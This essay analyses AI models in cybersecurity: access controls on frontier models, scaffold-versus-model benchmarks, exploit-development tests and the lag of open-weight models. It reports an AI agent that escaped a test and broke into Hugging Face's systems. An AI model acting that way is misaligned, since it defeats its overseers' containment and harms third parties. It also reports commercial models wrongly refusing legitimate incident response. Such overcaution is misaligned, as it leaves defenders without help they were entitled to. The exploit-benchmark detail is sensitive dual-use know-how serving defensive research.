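The National Academies accept that controlled access and limits on distributing models may gain time, but consider them "unlikely to be durable" when technology spreads so quickly around the world. Supporters of differential access can agree, since their plan assumes that the abilities will spread. The National Academies also expect AI to favour attackers in the near term and perhaps defenders in the longer term, which is a reason to want a delay. But if the controls won't last, restricting access can't substitute for repairing software. A delay also becomes less valuable as open-weight models catch up.

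AISLE worries that defence could come to depend on one supplier, which is part of Fort's case for models that defenders run themselves. The export order showed that this risk is real, since companies using Mythos 5 for defence lost it that same day because of a report about the safeguards on Fable 5. Aspen Digital says organisations now have to plan for losing access to the best models, whether through government action or a vendor's own restrictions.

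The usual answer to this is to keep a second supplier. AISLE, whose system can switch between models, has an interest in raising the worry. Switching would have worked well in June, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's older models were still available. But a second supplier in the US would not help if the government issued an order covering all American suppliers. An organisation that wants to guard against that needs a model it can run itself, even if it is somewhat weaker.

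Critics also argue that restriction shuts out smaller defenders. Glasswing's launch partners are very large organisations, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which compete with security firms that had no access. Aspen Digital argues that the US government has prioritised restricting models over helping critical infrastructure operators defend themselves, while attackers can download open-weight models with fewer safeguards.

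Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt partly answer this by noting that Glasswing's partners make software that almost everyone uses. When Microsoft repairs Windows, a small hospital benefits even if it has never used Mythos. This doesn't help with specialised software that no partner makes or scans. Giving the hospital access to Mythos might not help much either, because someone has to judge what the model reports. Aspen Digital itself warns that handing out models without the capacity to check their findings "delivers noise without signal".

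This reply doesn't work for defenders who have the skills and lack only permission. In July an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later revealed that the agent was running on OpenAI's models and had escaped from a test. When Hugging Face tried to investigate using leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked its requests. Anthropic lists incident response among the uses that Fable's classifiers are not meant to block, so such refusals are mistakes by at least one developer's standards. A programme for vetted users could prevent them, but only for companies that joined before they were attacked. Hugging Face finished the investigation with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines.

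## Does the model or the scaffold account for more of the performance?

A defender who has to fall back on a weaker model, as Hugging Face did in July, loses much more if the model accounts for most of the performance than if the scaffold does. Many published results can't separate the two because they change both at once. For example, Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) reports that, on a test of finding one type of flaw, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 39% with a plain prompt and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 32% in Claude Code. GLM-5.2 may be the better model for this task, or Claude Code may be a poor scaffold for it.

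### What a clean test looks like

A clean test runs two models in each of two scaffolds and compares the four results. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a benchmark that crosses four scaffolds with eleven models, compares scaffolds only with the model fixed and models only with the scaffold fixed. The four results also show whether the two interact, meaning that the benefit of a better model depends on the scaffold around it. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of 66 configurations that found this interaction, in which the ranking of leading models changed with the scaffold.

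The question is harder to answer because the model and the scaffold interact, so the gain from improving one depends on the other. In the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws, a weak model in a poor scaffold found 2 and a strong model in a good one found 48. A company that upgrades its model first gains 4 findings from the model and then 42 from the scaffold. If it upgrades the scaffold first, it gains 14 findings from the scaffold and then 32 from the model. The model accounts for either 9% or 70% of the same improvement, depending on the order. We can still say how much a better model helps in a particular scaffold, but not what share of the performance it accounts for in general.

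The answer also depends on the test, because whichever varies more, the models or the scaffolds, tends to look more important. For example, testing eight models of very different quality in two similar scaffolds will make the model look decisive.

### GPT-5 in three scaffolds

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a nearly clean test of this question on a live network. Ten professionals and several AI agents looked for vulnerabilities in a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 for about ten hours of work.

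Each vulnerability was worth points for how hard it was to find and exploit, plus 1 to 8 points for its severity. Someone who confirmed a vulnerability without exploiting it got no exploitation points and took a small deduction.

Lin and colleagues also built a scaffold, ARTEMIS. Its supervisor splits the work among sub-agents and writes instructions for each, and a separate module checks their findings. ARTEMIS periodically summarises its progress, clears the model's context and resumes, so it can run for many hours. The other scaffolds included Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and CyAgent, a simpler agent from academic security research.

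| Model | Scaffold | Score | Professionals it beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, with a mix of models as supervisor | ARTEMIS | 95.2 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-5 | ARTEMIS | 53.2 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-5 | Codex | 38.6 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | CyAgent | 23.6 | None |
| GPT-5 | CyAgent | 19.4 | None |

GPT-5 beat half the professionals in the ARTEMIS scaffold and came last in another. In a fourth scaffold, Incalmo, it stalled early and found nothing. Run time explains part of the difference. Codex stopped within 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while ARTEMIS ran for the full ten hours that counted.

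The table also suggests that the effect of changing the model depends strongly on the scaffold. Replacing GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4 raised the score by 4 points in CyAgent, while a similar change in ARTEMIS raised it by 42. Both versions of ARTEMIS submitted 11 findings, but 82% were valid in the Claude-based version and 55% in the GPT-5 version. The comparison is somewhat imperfect because the Claude-based version also had a different supervisor, which drew on five models, and cost $944 to run instead of $291. Each score comes from a single run.

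ARTEMIS made little difference on short tasks. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. They say ARTEMIS improves planning and organisation but doesn't add to the model's knowledge of security, so they don't expect it to help much with a single small target.

The researchers also retested ARTEMIS on four vulnerabilities that people had found and it had missed. With hints, ARTEMIS running GPT-5 found all four at least once. The model could do the work but had not recognised where to look. A specialist's rules or a better model could have filled that gap.

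### Swapping models in a fixed scaffold

The security firm Hacktron kept the scaffold fixed and varied the model. *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, describes how the firm ran eight models in its own scaffold and had each search for flaws in Fider, a small open-source app for collecting user feedback. The firm scored the models on 15 flaws that Fider's maintainers had patched after the models' training data ended. The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look up the fixes.

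The weighted scores ranged from 89% for GPT-5.5 to 20% for the open-weight MiniMax M3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 77%, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4, scored 69%. All eight models had the same scaffold, but one critical flaw was found only by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Pedhapati and colleagues conclude that some bugs are beyond a given model, whatever scaffold it has.

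But GPT-5.5 scored only 49% in Codex, where it found one of the three critical flaws instead of all three. DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 both beat that score in Hacktron's scaffold. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only slightly higher in Hacktron's scaffold (46%) than in Claude Code (43%), well below the older Sonnet 4.6. Pedhapati and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that Anthropic's safeguards interfered or that the model wrongly dismissed real findings. Opus's low score could also reflect ordinary unevenness between model versions, since AISI's *More compute, more capability* mentions that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks.

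The consultancy SRLabs tested whether a model small enough to run on a laptop could replace a cloud model in security reviews. In *Beyond Fable*, Nohl describes having several models review a financial app, first with one long prompt and then with the same instructions split into steps.

| Test | Model | Plainer set-up | Fuller set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedhapati and colleagues, weighted score | Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 46% |
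| Pedhapati and colleagues, weighted score | GPT-5.5 | 49% | 89% |
| Nohl, number of findings | Gemma 4 | 12 | 17 |
| Nohl, number of findings | Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 43 |
| Nohl, number of findings | GLM-5 | 28 | 54 |

In both tests and the ARTEMIS study, the models that did better in the plainer set-up also gained more from the fuller one. We would expect this if model and scaffold are complements. None of the three is strong evidence by itself. Hacktron sells the scaffold that won, and its plainer set-up was a different product for each model. Nohl counted findings without confirming that each was real, and gave the smaller models more detailed instructions than the larger ones.

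Nohl concludes instead that prompt design matters more than model size. His best evidence comes from Qwen3.6, which uses about 3 billion parameters at a time and runs on a laptop. It produced 49 findings on the financial app, compared with 43 for Claude Opus 4.6. On a voting app, it led 34 to 26.

However, Claude wrote the step-by-step prompts that Qwen3.6 followed. Claude worked from a list of files and other descriptions of the app, without seeing its code. When Nohl compared prompts by Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, Qwen3.6 found different flaws with each. So a leading model designed part of the scaffold that made the small model competitive. A defender without access to leading models would need another source for that design, perhaps a specialist.

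One result goes against the pattern in the table. In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo found that open-weight models trailed Claude Opus on harder targets but that a good harness closed most of the gap. A scaffold narrows the gap only if weaker models gain more from it than the stronger one does. That can happen when the stronger model already finds nearly everything, leaving little for a better scaffold to add. It can also happen when the scaffold supplies something that only the weaker models lack, as richer context seemed to do in the tests by Doria and colleagues.

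Iozzo also gives the model some of the credit. GLM-5.1 matched Opus across the board. It shares its pretrained model with GLM-5, but its developer improved it through post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model how to carry out tasks. Post-training changes the model's weights, so a company with a good harness and the older GLM-5 would not have had the same result.

### Agent architectures for offensive security

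In *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, David and Gervais (2026) compared five agent architectures and three models. They built 20 small target programs with one flaw each and tested every combination of architecture and model on each program, with and without access to the source code, for a total of 600 runs. They kept prompts, tools and spending limits the same throughout and counted a run as a success only if the agent demonstrated the right flaw.

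| What varied | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 36.7% | 64.2% |
| Model | 47.5% | 52.0% |
| Source code hidden or visible | 32.7% | 67.0% |
| Compiled program or web service | 25.3% | 74.3% |

At first sight this is a clear win for the scaffold over the model. But the best architecture is just three copies of the single agent, which work separately, after which software keeps the strongest result. It succeeded in 64.2% of runs, against 50.8% for one copy, and cost about three times as much per run. Its advantage over the single agent therefore comes from extra attempts, which anybody can buy. (If the three attempts had been independent, they would have succeeded about 88% of the time. They did much worse because the copies tended to fail on the same targets.)

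More coordination made the system perform worse and cost more. The worst architecture had a design fault. Its planner listed possible flaws but tested only the first one, whereas the single agent worked down its list.

David and Gervais tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2, which happened to perform similarly on programs of 15 to 44 lines. The small gap between these three doesn't show that models matter little. Whether an agent could read the source code affected performance more than either the architecture or the model did, which supports the view that context is decisive.

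*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone et al., 2026) tested one model, alias2-mini, on 33 Cybench challenges and changed only the scaffold. The model solved 15 challenges in Claude Code, 15 in Codex, 10 in each of two lighter scaffolds, and 7 in a scaffold that stopped after $10 or 100 turns. Claude Code used about three times as many tokens as Codex for the same score, so using more tokens didn't always help.

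No scaffold solved every challenge that the others did. Four scaffolds solved 17 challenges between them when working separately and 19 when they shared notes as they worked. With one run per challenge, a difference of a few solves could be luck. Most of the researchers work at Alias Robotics, which supplies the model and developed some of the scaffolds.

### Whether scaffolds matter less as models improve

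Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose a mid-level model because they expected a leading model to solve the easier challenges in any scaffold, which would have reduced the differences between scaffolds that they wanted to measure. Similarly, *Cochise* (2026), which presents a scaffold for simulated attacks, cites earlier work in which a minimal harness was enough for leading models, while extra structure helped smaller models attack several machines in sequence.

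The figures that most favour this argument come from software engineering, not security. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collects results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.6% to 53.6% of them depending on the scaffold, a spread of 20 points. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was 73.2% to 77.6%, a spread of 4.4 points. By this measure, the scaffold's influence fell by more than three quarters.

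This comparison is unreliable because both ranges mix model versions. In the newer range, the 73.2% belongs to Opus 4 and the 77.6% to Opus 4.5, so the spread includes a difference between models. In the older range, the lowest entry dates from June 2024, so it must have used an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than the October 2024 version that Guo and colleagues give for the entries where they specify one. The other five scaffolds range from 49.0% to 53.6%, a spread of 4.6 points. That is almost the same as the spread for the newer models, so a single old entry produces nearly all of the apparent decline in spread.

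The score ceiling also limits how much a scaffold can help a stronger model. A model that already solves three quarters of the problems can gain at most 25 points. The percentage drop in failures is a fairer measure. Between the worst and best scaffolds, failures fell by 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 16% for the two Opus models. By this measure, the scaffold's benefit still declines from Sonnet to Opus, but much less than it does when measured in points.

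An easy test can hide large differences between AI systems. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 problems in a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, many of them because the grading could reject correct answers. Eleven AI systems scored between 87.2% and 99.4% on the 642 problems that remained, a gap of 12 points. On the 51 hardest, the same systems scored between 52.9% and 98.0%, a gap of 45 points.

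Scaffolds also look more important on harder programming tests. Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the original SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, Guo and colleagues found spreads across scaffolds of 13.7 points for GPT-5.3-Codex, 18.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The older GPT-5 had a spread of 15.7, so there is no sign that the spread is shrinking in newer models. These spreads come from leaderboard entries by many teams, though, and a spread tends to widen as more people try more scaffolds.

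The same leaderboard contains a small version of the clean test, with two scaffolds and two successive models.

| | Terminus 2 | Codex | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.2% | 49.6% | 14.4 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.0% | 62.9% | 8.9 points |

The better scaffold added fewer points to GPT-5.2's score than to GPT-5's. But it cut failures by 19% for GPT-5.2 and 22% for GPT-5, so it was almost as useful to the newer model.

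Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, ran a controlled test, also in software engineering. They tested every combination of three models and three general-purpose scaffolds three times on 65 tasks that involved speeding up slow software. The best model beat the worst by 12.7 points on average. The scaffolds differed by at most 3.3 points, which could have been due to chance. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) similarly found that success rates differed by at most 8 points across three harnesses, although tokens used per solved task varied by a factor of 40.

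Zhang and colleagues then gave one combination of model and scaffold a tool that measures where a program spends its time. Its score rose from 39.4 to 47.7 in a single run, a larger gain than any average difference between their scaffolds. Adding a tool suited to the task may therefore improve performance much more than switching between general coding agents. Specialised security systems such as AISLE's and Cloudflare's resemble the added tool more than they resemble a general agent, so the small differences between general scaffolds are weak evidence against the value of these systems.

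### How the token budget confuses the comparison

Extra computing can make a scaffold look better than it is, as it did with David and Gervais's best architecture and probably, to some extent, with ARTEMIS. It can do the same for a model. If a developer tests its new model with 50 million tokens per task and compares the result with an older score obtained with 2.5 million, some of the improvement comes from the larger budget.

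A larger token budget can improve performance greatly. When AISI raised the limit on its narrow cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated time horizon of the best models (the length of task they usually manage) rose from about 2 hours to about 14. With the smaller budget, AISI had found that the time horizon doubled every 4.7 months as new models came out. At that pace, the same increase would have taken about 13 months. No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

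A small budget can also hide real differences between models, because newer models make better use of long attempts. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that newer models solved harder security challenges, and did so more reliably, and that all ten models tested on those challenges were still improving when they reached 50 million tokens.

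A model can use a large budget only if the scaffold supports it, for example by condensing the record of a long attempt. AISI says its comparison of models in the same type of scaffold suggests that the ability to use a large budget depends on the model, but that it can't precisely separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

Giving every system the same budget helps, but the result can depend on whether that budget is measured in tokens, money or time. If a cheap model needs three times as many tokens as an expensive one but costs a fifth as much to run, a token limit would favour the expensive model and a spending limit would favour the cheap one. Spending is usually the better measure for an attacker or defender with a fixed amount of money. Time may matter more when both sides are racing to act on a newly published fix.

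### What would settle the question

The missing experiment would test every combination of several model generations, several scaffolds (from a plain loop to a full specialist system) and several budgets, with repeated runs of each. The tasks would have to be hard enough that no combination came close to a perfect score, and they would have to use unpublished flaws so that models couldn't have memorized them. Somebody who sells neither models nor scaffolds should choose the targets and count the false positives.

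Testing how much the model and the scaffold each contribute need not be expensive. Running four models in each of four scaffolds, on 50 tasks with five attempts at each, would take 4,000 runs. AISI paid an average of about $10 per run at 50 million tokens, so the total would be roughly $40,000 for one token budget. Using the strongest models and hiring experts to check the findings would add to that, but the total would still be tiny compared with the $100 million in credits that Anthropic set aside for Project Glasswing.

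Getting access to the systems and models is the harder problem. AISLE keeps its best system private, and Anthropic and OpenAI decide who can use their strongest models without safeguards. AISI already tests such models on its cyber ranges, so it could run the experiment if a firm like AISLE lent it a system.

Firms like AISLE could expect their systems to stay valuable if a good scaffold kept removing about the same share of failures from each new generation of models. If that share fell towards zero on hard tasks, their advantage would disappear as models improved. If the strongest models gained the most from scaffolding, as they did in the ARTEMIS, Hacktron and SRLabs tests, the firms with the best scaffolds would also lose the most from being denied access to the best models.

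## Is finding weaknesses or exploiting them the scarce skill?

How much the model matters may also depend on whether the task is finding weaknesses or exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6 found hundreds of serious flaws in open-source software but rarely managed to exploit one in Firefox, and Anthropic called the few exploits it built "crude".

AISLE's evidence is mostly about discovery, while Anthropic's strongest evidence is about exploits. Fort also asked seven of his cheap models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and graded their plans between B and A. But when he described a practical obstacle that Mythos Preview had overcome, none of them found its solution. Several proposed alternatives, which he didn't test. Fort accepts that Mythos-class models have a real advantage in this kind of invention, though he expects the gap would narrow if the cheap models had tools.

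### Epoch AI's index

In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on each skill separately. For exploit development, it combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. Developers test their models on different benchmarks, so a simple average would be misleading. This kind of index uses the same set of scores to estimate both the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model, which makes it possible to compare models that were tested on few of the same benchmarks.

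Most of the benchmarks involve building exploits or carrying out simulated attacks, and only one is explicitly about defence. Epoch AI also adjusted for benchmarks on which a perfect score is impossible. For example, ExploitGym contains 898 real flaws, but its developers estimate that only 60–70% of them can lead to full control of the program, so Epoch AI counts 65% as a perfect score.

Scores on the index had followed a roughly straight line since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received in April was about 7 months ahead of that line (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), so the earlier trend would have reached its score around November. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months). These intervals overlap, so we can't tell from the index alone how far apart the two models were.

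Epoch AI also explains why some people saw no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some comparisons used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

Much of the evidence for Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's cyber ranges and Anthropic's own test on smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency). Anthropic supported the development of ExploitBench and ExploitGym and ran its own models on both, which is a reason for some caution. But ExploitBench grades exploits automatically, and its creators checked Anthropic's results.

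### ExploitBench

ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. V8 is a hard target, and Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each flaw, even though the flaws are already public. Lee and Brumley give the model a short description of the flaw, the code of the official fix and a working copy of the vulnerable version with the normal protections switched on. The fix shows where the flaw is, so the test involves almost no discovery.

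Each attempt lasts up to 300 turns, each made up of one round of thinking and one tool use. The 16 milestones fall into five levels. A model has to reach the faulty code, trigger the flaw visibly (for instance, by causing a crash), gain some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, extend that control beyond the sandbox, and finally take over the program and run its own code. Software checks every milestone using secret values that change each time, so a model can't pass by claiming success.

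The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which a model reached each level in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Beyond the sandbox | Ran its own code | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
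| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |

Mythos Preview triggered about a third more flaws than GPT-5.5 but got beyond the sandbox on ten times as many. It cost four times as much per attempt. A higher turn limit probably wouldn't have closed the gap, because the other models' failed attempts ended at many different points rather than clustering at the 300-turn limit.

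GPT-5.5 did a little better in a different scaffold, OpenAI's own Codex, where it exploited one flaw to run its own code. The average attempt cost only $10. Coaching during the attempt raised the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained some control from 13 to 22, but it cut Gemini's number from 16 to 8. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley works, credits GPT-5.5 with two full exploits and with getting past the sandbox about half the time. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's 2 flaws out of 41. No scaffold in the study brought a public model near Mythos Preview's 18 full exploits. Lee and Brumley didn't test a specialist system like AISLE's, so it's unknown how much one would add.

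One of the exploits also impressed Lee. According to Cheng and colleagues, Lee had once discussed the same plan with the person who wrote the original exploit for that flaw, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried it out without a published description to follow.

ExploitGym gave similar results. With some protections off and two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. One other model also frequently built exploits for the Linux kernel.

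### Why the gap widens after the crash

*Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested both steps on the same flaws. The researchers gave Anthropic's models, with safeguards off, recent security fixes for Firefox and Windows, and asked first for a crash and then for a working exploit.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, crashes | 11 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
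| Firefox, exploits | 2 | 8 |
| Windows, crashes | 15 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Windows, exploits | 0 | 8 |

The models perform similarly on crashes but very differently on exploits. Part of the reason may be that an exploit needs several steps to work in a row. Suppose one model gets each step right 90% of the time and another 60% of the time. On a one-step task, the better model succeeds one and a half times as often. On a five-step task, it succeeds 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and the other model 8% of the time (0.6⁵), a more than sevenfold difference. A moderate lead in general ability could therefore produce a large lead in exploit development, without any specialized ability. This explanation fits Anthropic's account of where the skill came from, as well as the Windows results, where in several attempts Opus 4.8 built most of the pieces of an exploit but couldn't join them together.

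Exploiting isn't always harder than finding, though. The security vendor Forescout gave eight models two short pieces of flawed code, and all eight identified the flaws. Four then built an exploit for a simple practice program, and two of those, Opus 4.6 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5, also exploited a harder one. (OpenAI's model refused both exploit tasks, so its ability is unknown.)

Forescout then asked the same models to find a critical flaw in OpenNDS, software for the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. Although Kimi K2.5 could exploit a flaw in an exercise, it reported only false positives in all five of its runs on this real program. Opus 4.6 found a real flaw in three of five runs, including one that Forescout's own analysts had missed. People who say that discovery has become easy often mean recognising a flaw in a short piece of code, which is much easier than searching a whole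 project.

### How much better Mythos Preview is at discovery

Models were scoring close to the maximum on discovery benchmarks, so Epoch AI looked at the flaws that 21 organisations publicly recorded. The number rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just as companies started using Mythos Preview.

The timing is suggestive, but spending on the search for weaknesses also surged in those months, through Project Glasswing's credits and an OpenAI programme. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding weaknesses, but that it was unclear how much better it was than earlier models on the same budget.

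Two of Anthropic's internal tests come closer to a fair comparison. In the test described earlier, which gave each model one run at each of about 7,000 entry points, Opus 4.6 caused roughly 260 crashes of the two mildest grades and Mythos Preview caused 595, according to Carlini and colleagues. In a later test on similar software, Mythos Preview triggered a crash 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview therefore seems better at discovery, by a factor of about two at most in these tests. But it also costs several times as much as Opus 4.6, so someone with a fixed budget could give Opus 4.6 more runs. Anthropic hasn't published a comparison at equal spending.

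Bruce Schneier, a security writer who is reportedly an adviser to AISLE, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. He also criticised Anthropic for withholding the details that would let others check. That criticism is fair, but his flat denial goes further than the evidence, and he offers none for it in that post.

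The best-known case on the sceptics' side is curl. In May somebody with access to Mythos scanned its 178,000 lines of code and sent Daniel Stenberg a report with five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and judged three to be false positives and one an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing" and said he saw no evidence that the model found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier tools.

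Stenberg also said that earlier AI tools had already found many of the easier bugs, which is a reason not to read too much into this. Epoch AI inferred that those tools had found everything Mythos Preview would otherwise have found.

Later findings make it less likely that curl had nothing left to find. AISLE found six more vulnerabilities in August. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that a free scanning service from Anthropic found another five in November, and curl had by then confirmed 81 vulnerabilities during 2026. Unless all eleven of the vulnerabilities found in August and November were in code added after the May scan, that scan missed some. That weakens the case for Mythos as a finder of flaws, but it also means that one scan is a poor measure of what a model can find. AISLE claims in *Control Is the New Frontier in Security AI* that its own system also found flaws in OpenSSL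 and FreeBSD that remained after Mythos scans.

Other leading models found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs" when Cloudflare ran them through the same harness as Mythos Preview. Their reasoning was sometimes better than the engineers expected, but they would typically describe why a bug mattered and stop without establishing whether anyone could exploit it. Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into one serious attack. Cloudflare doesn't name the other models or give any counts, and as a Glasswing partner it had access that most companies lacked. Still, its account agrees closely with ExploitBench, where public models also triggered many of the flaws and then stalled.

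### The arithmetic of triage

When a scanner reports only that a bug might matter, a person has to check whether it does. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 10 of which contain a flaw, and each report takes a person half an hour to check. Two scanners each catch all 10, but one wrongly flags 50% of the sound functions and the other 1%. Checking every report would take about 2,500 hours for the first scanner and about 55 hours for the second.

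| False-positive rate | False alarms | Total reports | Share that are real | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,995 | 5,005 | 0.2% | About 2,500 hours |
| 1% | 100 | 110 | 9% | 55 hours |

Both scanners find every flaw, but the first creates more than a year of full-time work and the second about a week and a half. Even with the second, ten of every eleven flags are false alarms, because sound functions far outnumber flawed ones. A 50% false-alarm rate is a fair figure for a cheap model used alone, since most of the models in Fort's patched-code test raised false alarms more often than that.

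Now suppose the system has to demonstrate each flaw on a running copy of the program before reporting it, and can do this for 8 of the 10 real flaws and none of the false ones. A person then receives 8 reports and checks them in four hours. The other two real flaws are among the findings the system couldn't demonstrate, so the person saves time but may miss them.

The demonstration also moves work from people to machines, but that work still costs money. If each attempt costs $10, the attempts cost $1,100 for the more accurate scanner and about $50,000 for the other. A cheap model that flags half the program may therefore cost more overall.

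Forescout's search of OpenNDS worked much like this. Raptor, the open-source tool mentioned earlier, raised 72 alerts and discarded 66 of them by reasoning about the code. A second agent, with a running copy of the software, tried to trigger the remaining six and ruled out four. The last two were real and previously unknown. (Raptor had missed the flaw that Opus 4.6 found with a simple prompt, because the scanners it relied on couldn't follow that kind of code.)

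A crash is usually enough to prove that a memory error is real, and models could produce crashes before Mythos Preview. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real, although Opus 4.6 could hardly exploit anything. So a defender can rule out most false alarms about memory errors without a leading exploit developer.

A full exploit mainly helps show how serious a flaw is. Carlini and colleagues say they might have assumed from reading the FreeBSD code that a standard protection made the flaw harmless. Trying to exploit it showed that the protection didn't apply. Similarly, Mythos Preview gained full control of a Windows machine through a flaw that Microsoft had labelled "Exploitation Unlikely".

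Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview suggest that most of the weaknesses it reports are real but that its severity ratings are less reliable. By late May, security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 open-source findings that the model rated high or critical. Anthropic reports that 90.6% were real and that 62.4% deserved a rating of high or critical. In April, Anthropic had reported a better result from a smaller sample, in which its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases.

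A test can prove that a program misbehaves, but the maintainers still have to decide whether any attacker could benefit from it. In November, Anthropic's service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a way to reproduce the problem. Stenberg's team, which had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, found that 41 described real problems, but that only five were vulnerabilities and the other 36 were "just bugs".

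### What attackers, defenders and maintainers need

Exploit development is the scarcer skill for attackers, because published fixes often reveal the flaws to them. Turning such a fix into an exploit used to require scarce experts. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws. Mythos Preview built its eight Windows exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. An attacker also needs only one working exploit, so missing nine flaws out of ten matters much less to an attacker than to a defender.

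An exploit still has to reach its target and go unnoticed, and many attackers don't need one. According to Verizon figures cited by Axios, only about a quarter of attacks on companies with fewer than 1,000 employees involved exploiting a vulnerability.

Defenders who write their own software need to find as many flaws as possible and know which are real. Generally available models can do much of this, usually without building full exploits. A company that was refused access to Mythos Preview in the spring would therefore have lost more offensive capability than defensive capability. It would still have lost a way to prioritize repairs. Cloudflare, for example, used the model's ability to combine minor bugs to decide which ones to fix.

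Most organisations only use software that others wrote, so they can't do much with either skill. They have to install fixes before somebody exploits the flaws. Windows Autopatch, one of the faster systems for company computers, takes about a week to offer a fix to 90% of enrolled machines, which was comfortably fast when exploits took a month.

Maintainers of open-source software are short of time to judge reports and write fixes. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It was still early in the usual 90-day disclosure period, but some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, calls the situation since about March "high quality chaos", because many good reports have replaced the worthless AI-written ones of earlier years. He found the reports that curl received in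 November far too long. Some included a patch that was nearly right, but people usually had to write the fix, and eleven of the bugs were still open when he wrote. Nearly all of the findings were correct, but Stenberg is considering whether curl should leave the service that produced them if they stay this trivial.

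## How long does the lead of closed models last?

Restricting the best closed-weight models gives defenders a head start only until someone releases an equally capable open-weight model. In 2026, open-weight models have usually reached a given level of cyber ability four to seven months after closed ones.

### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers measure the lead by giving an open-weight model and a series of closed models the same tests, finding the closed model whose scores the open-weight model matches, and counting the time between the two releases. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. It did about as well on AISI's short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, so GLM-5.2 was four months behind.

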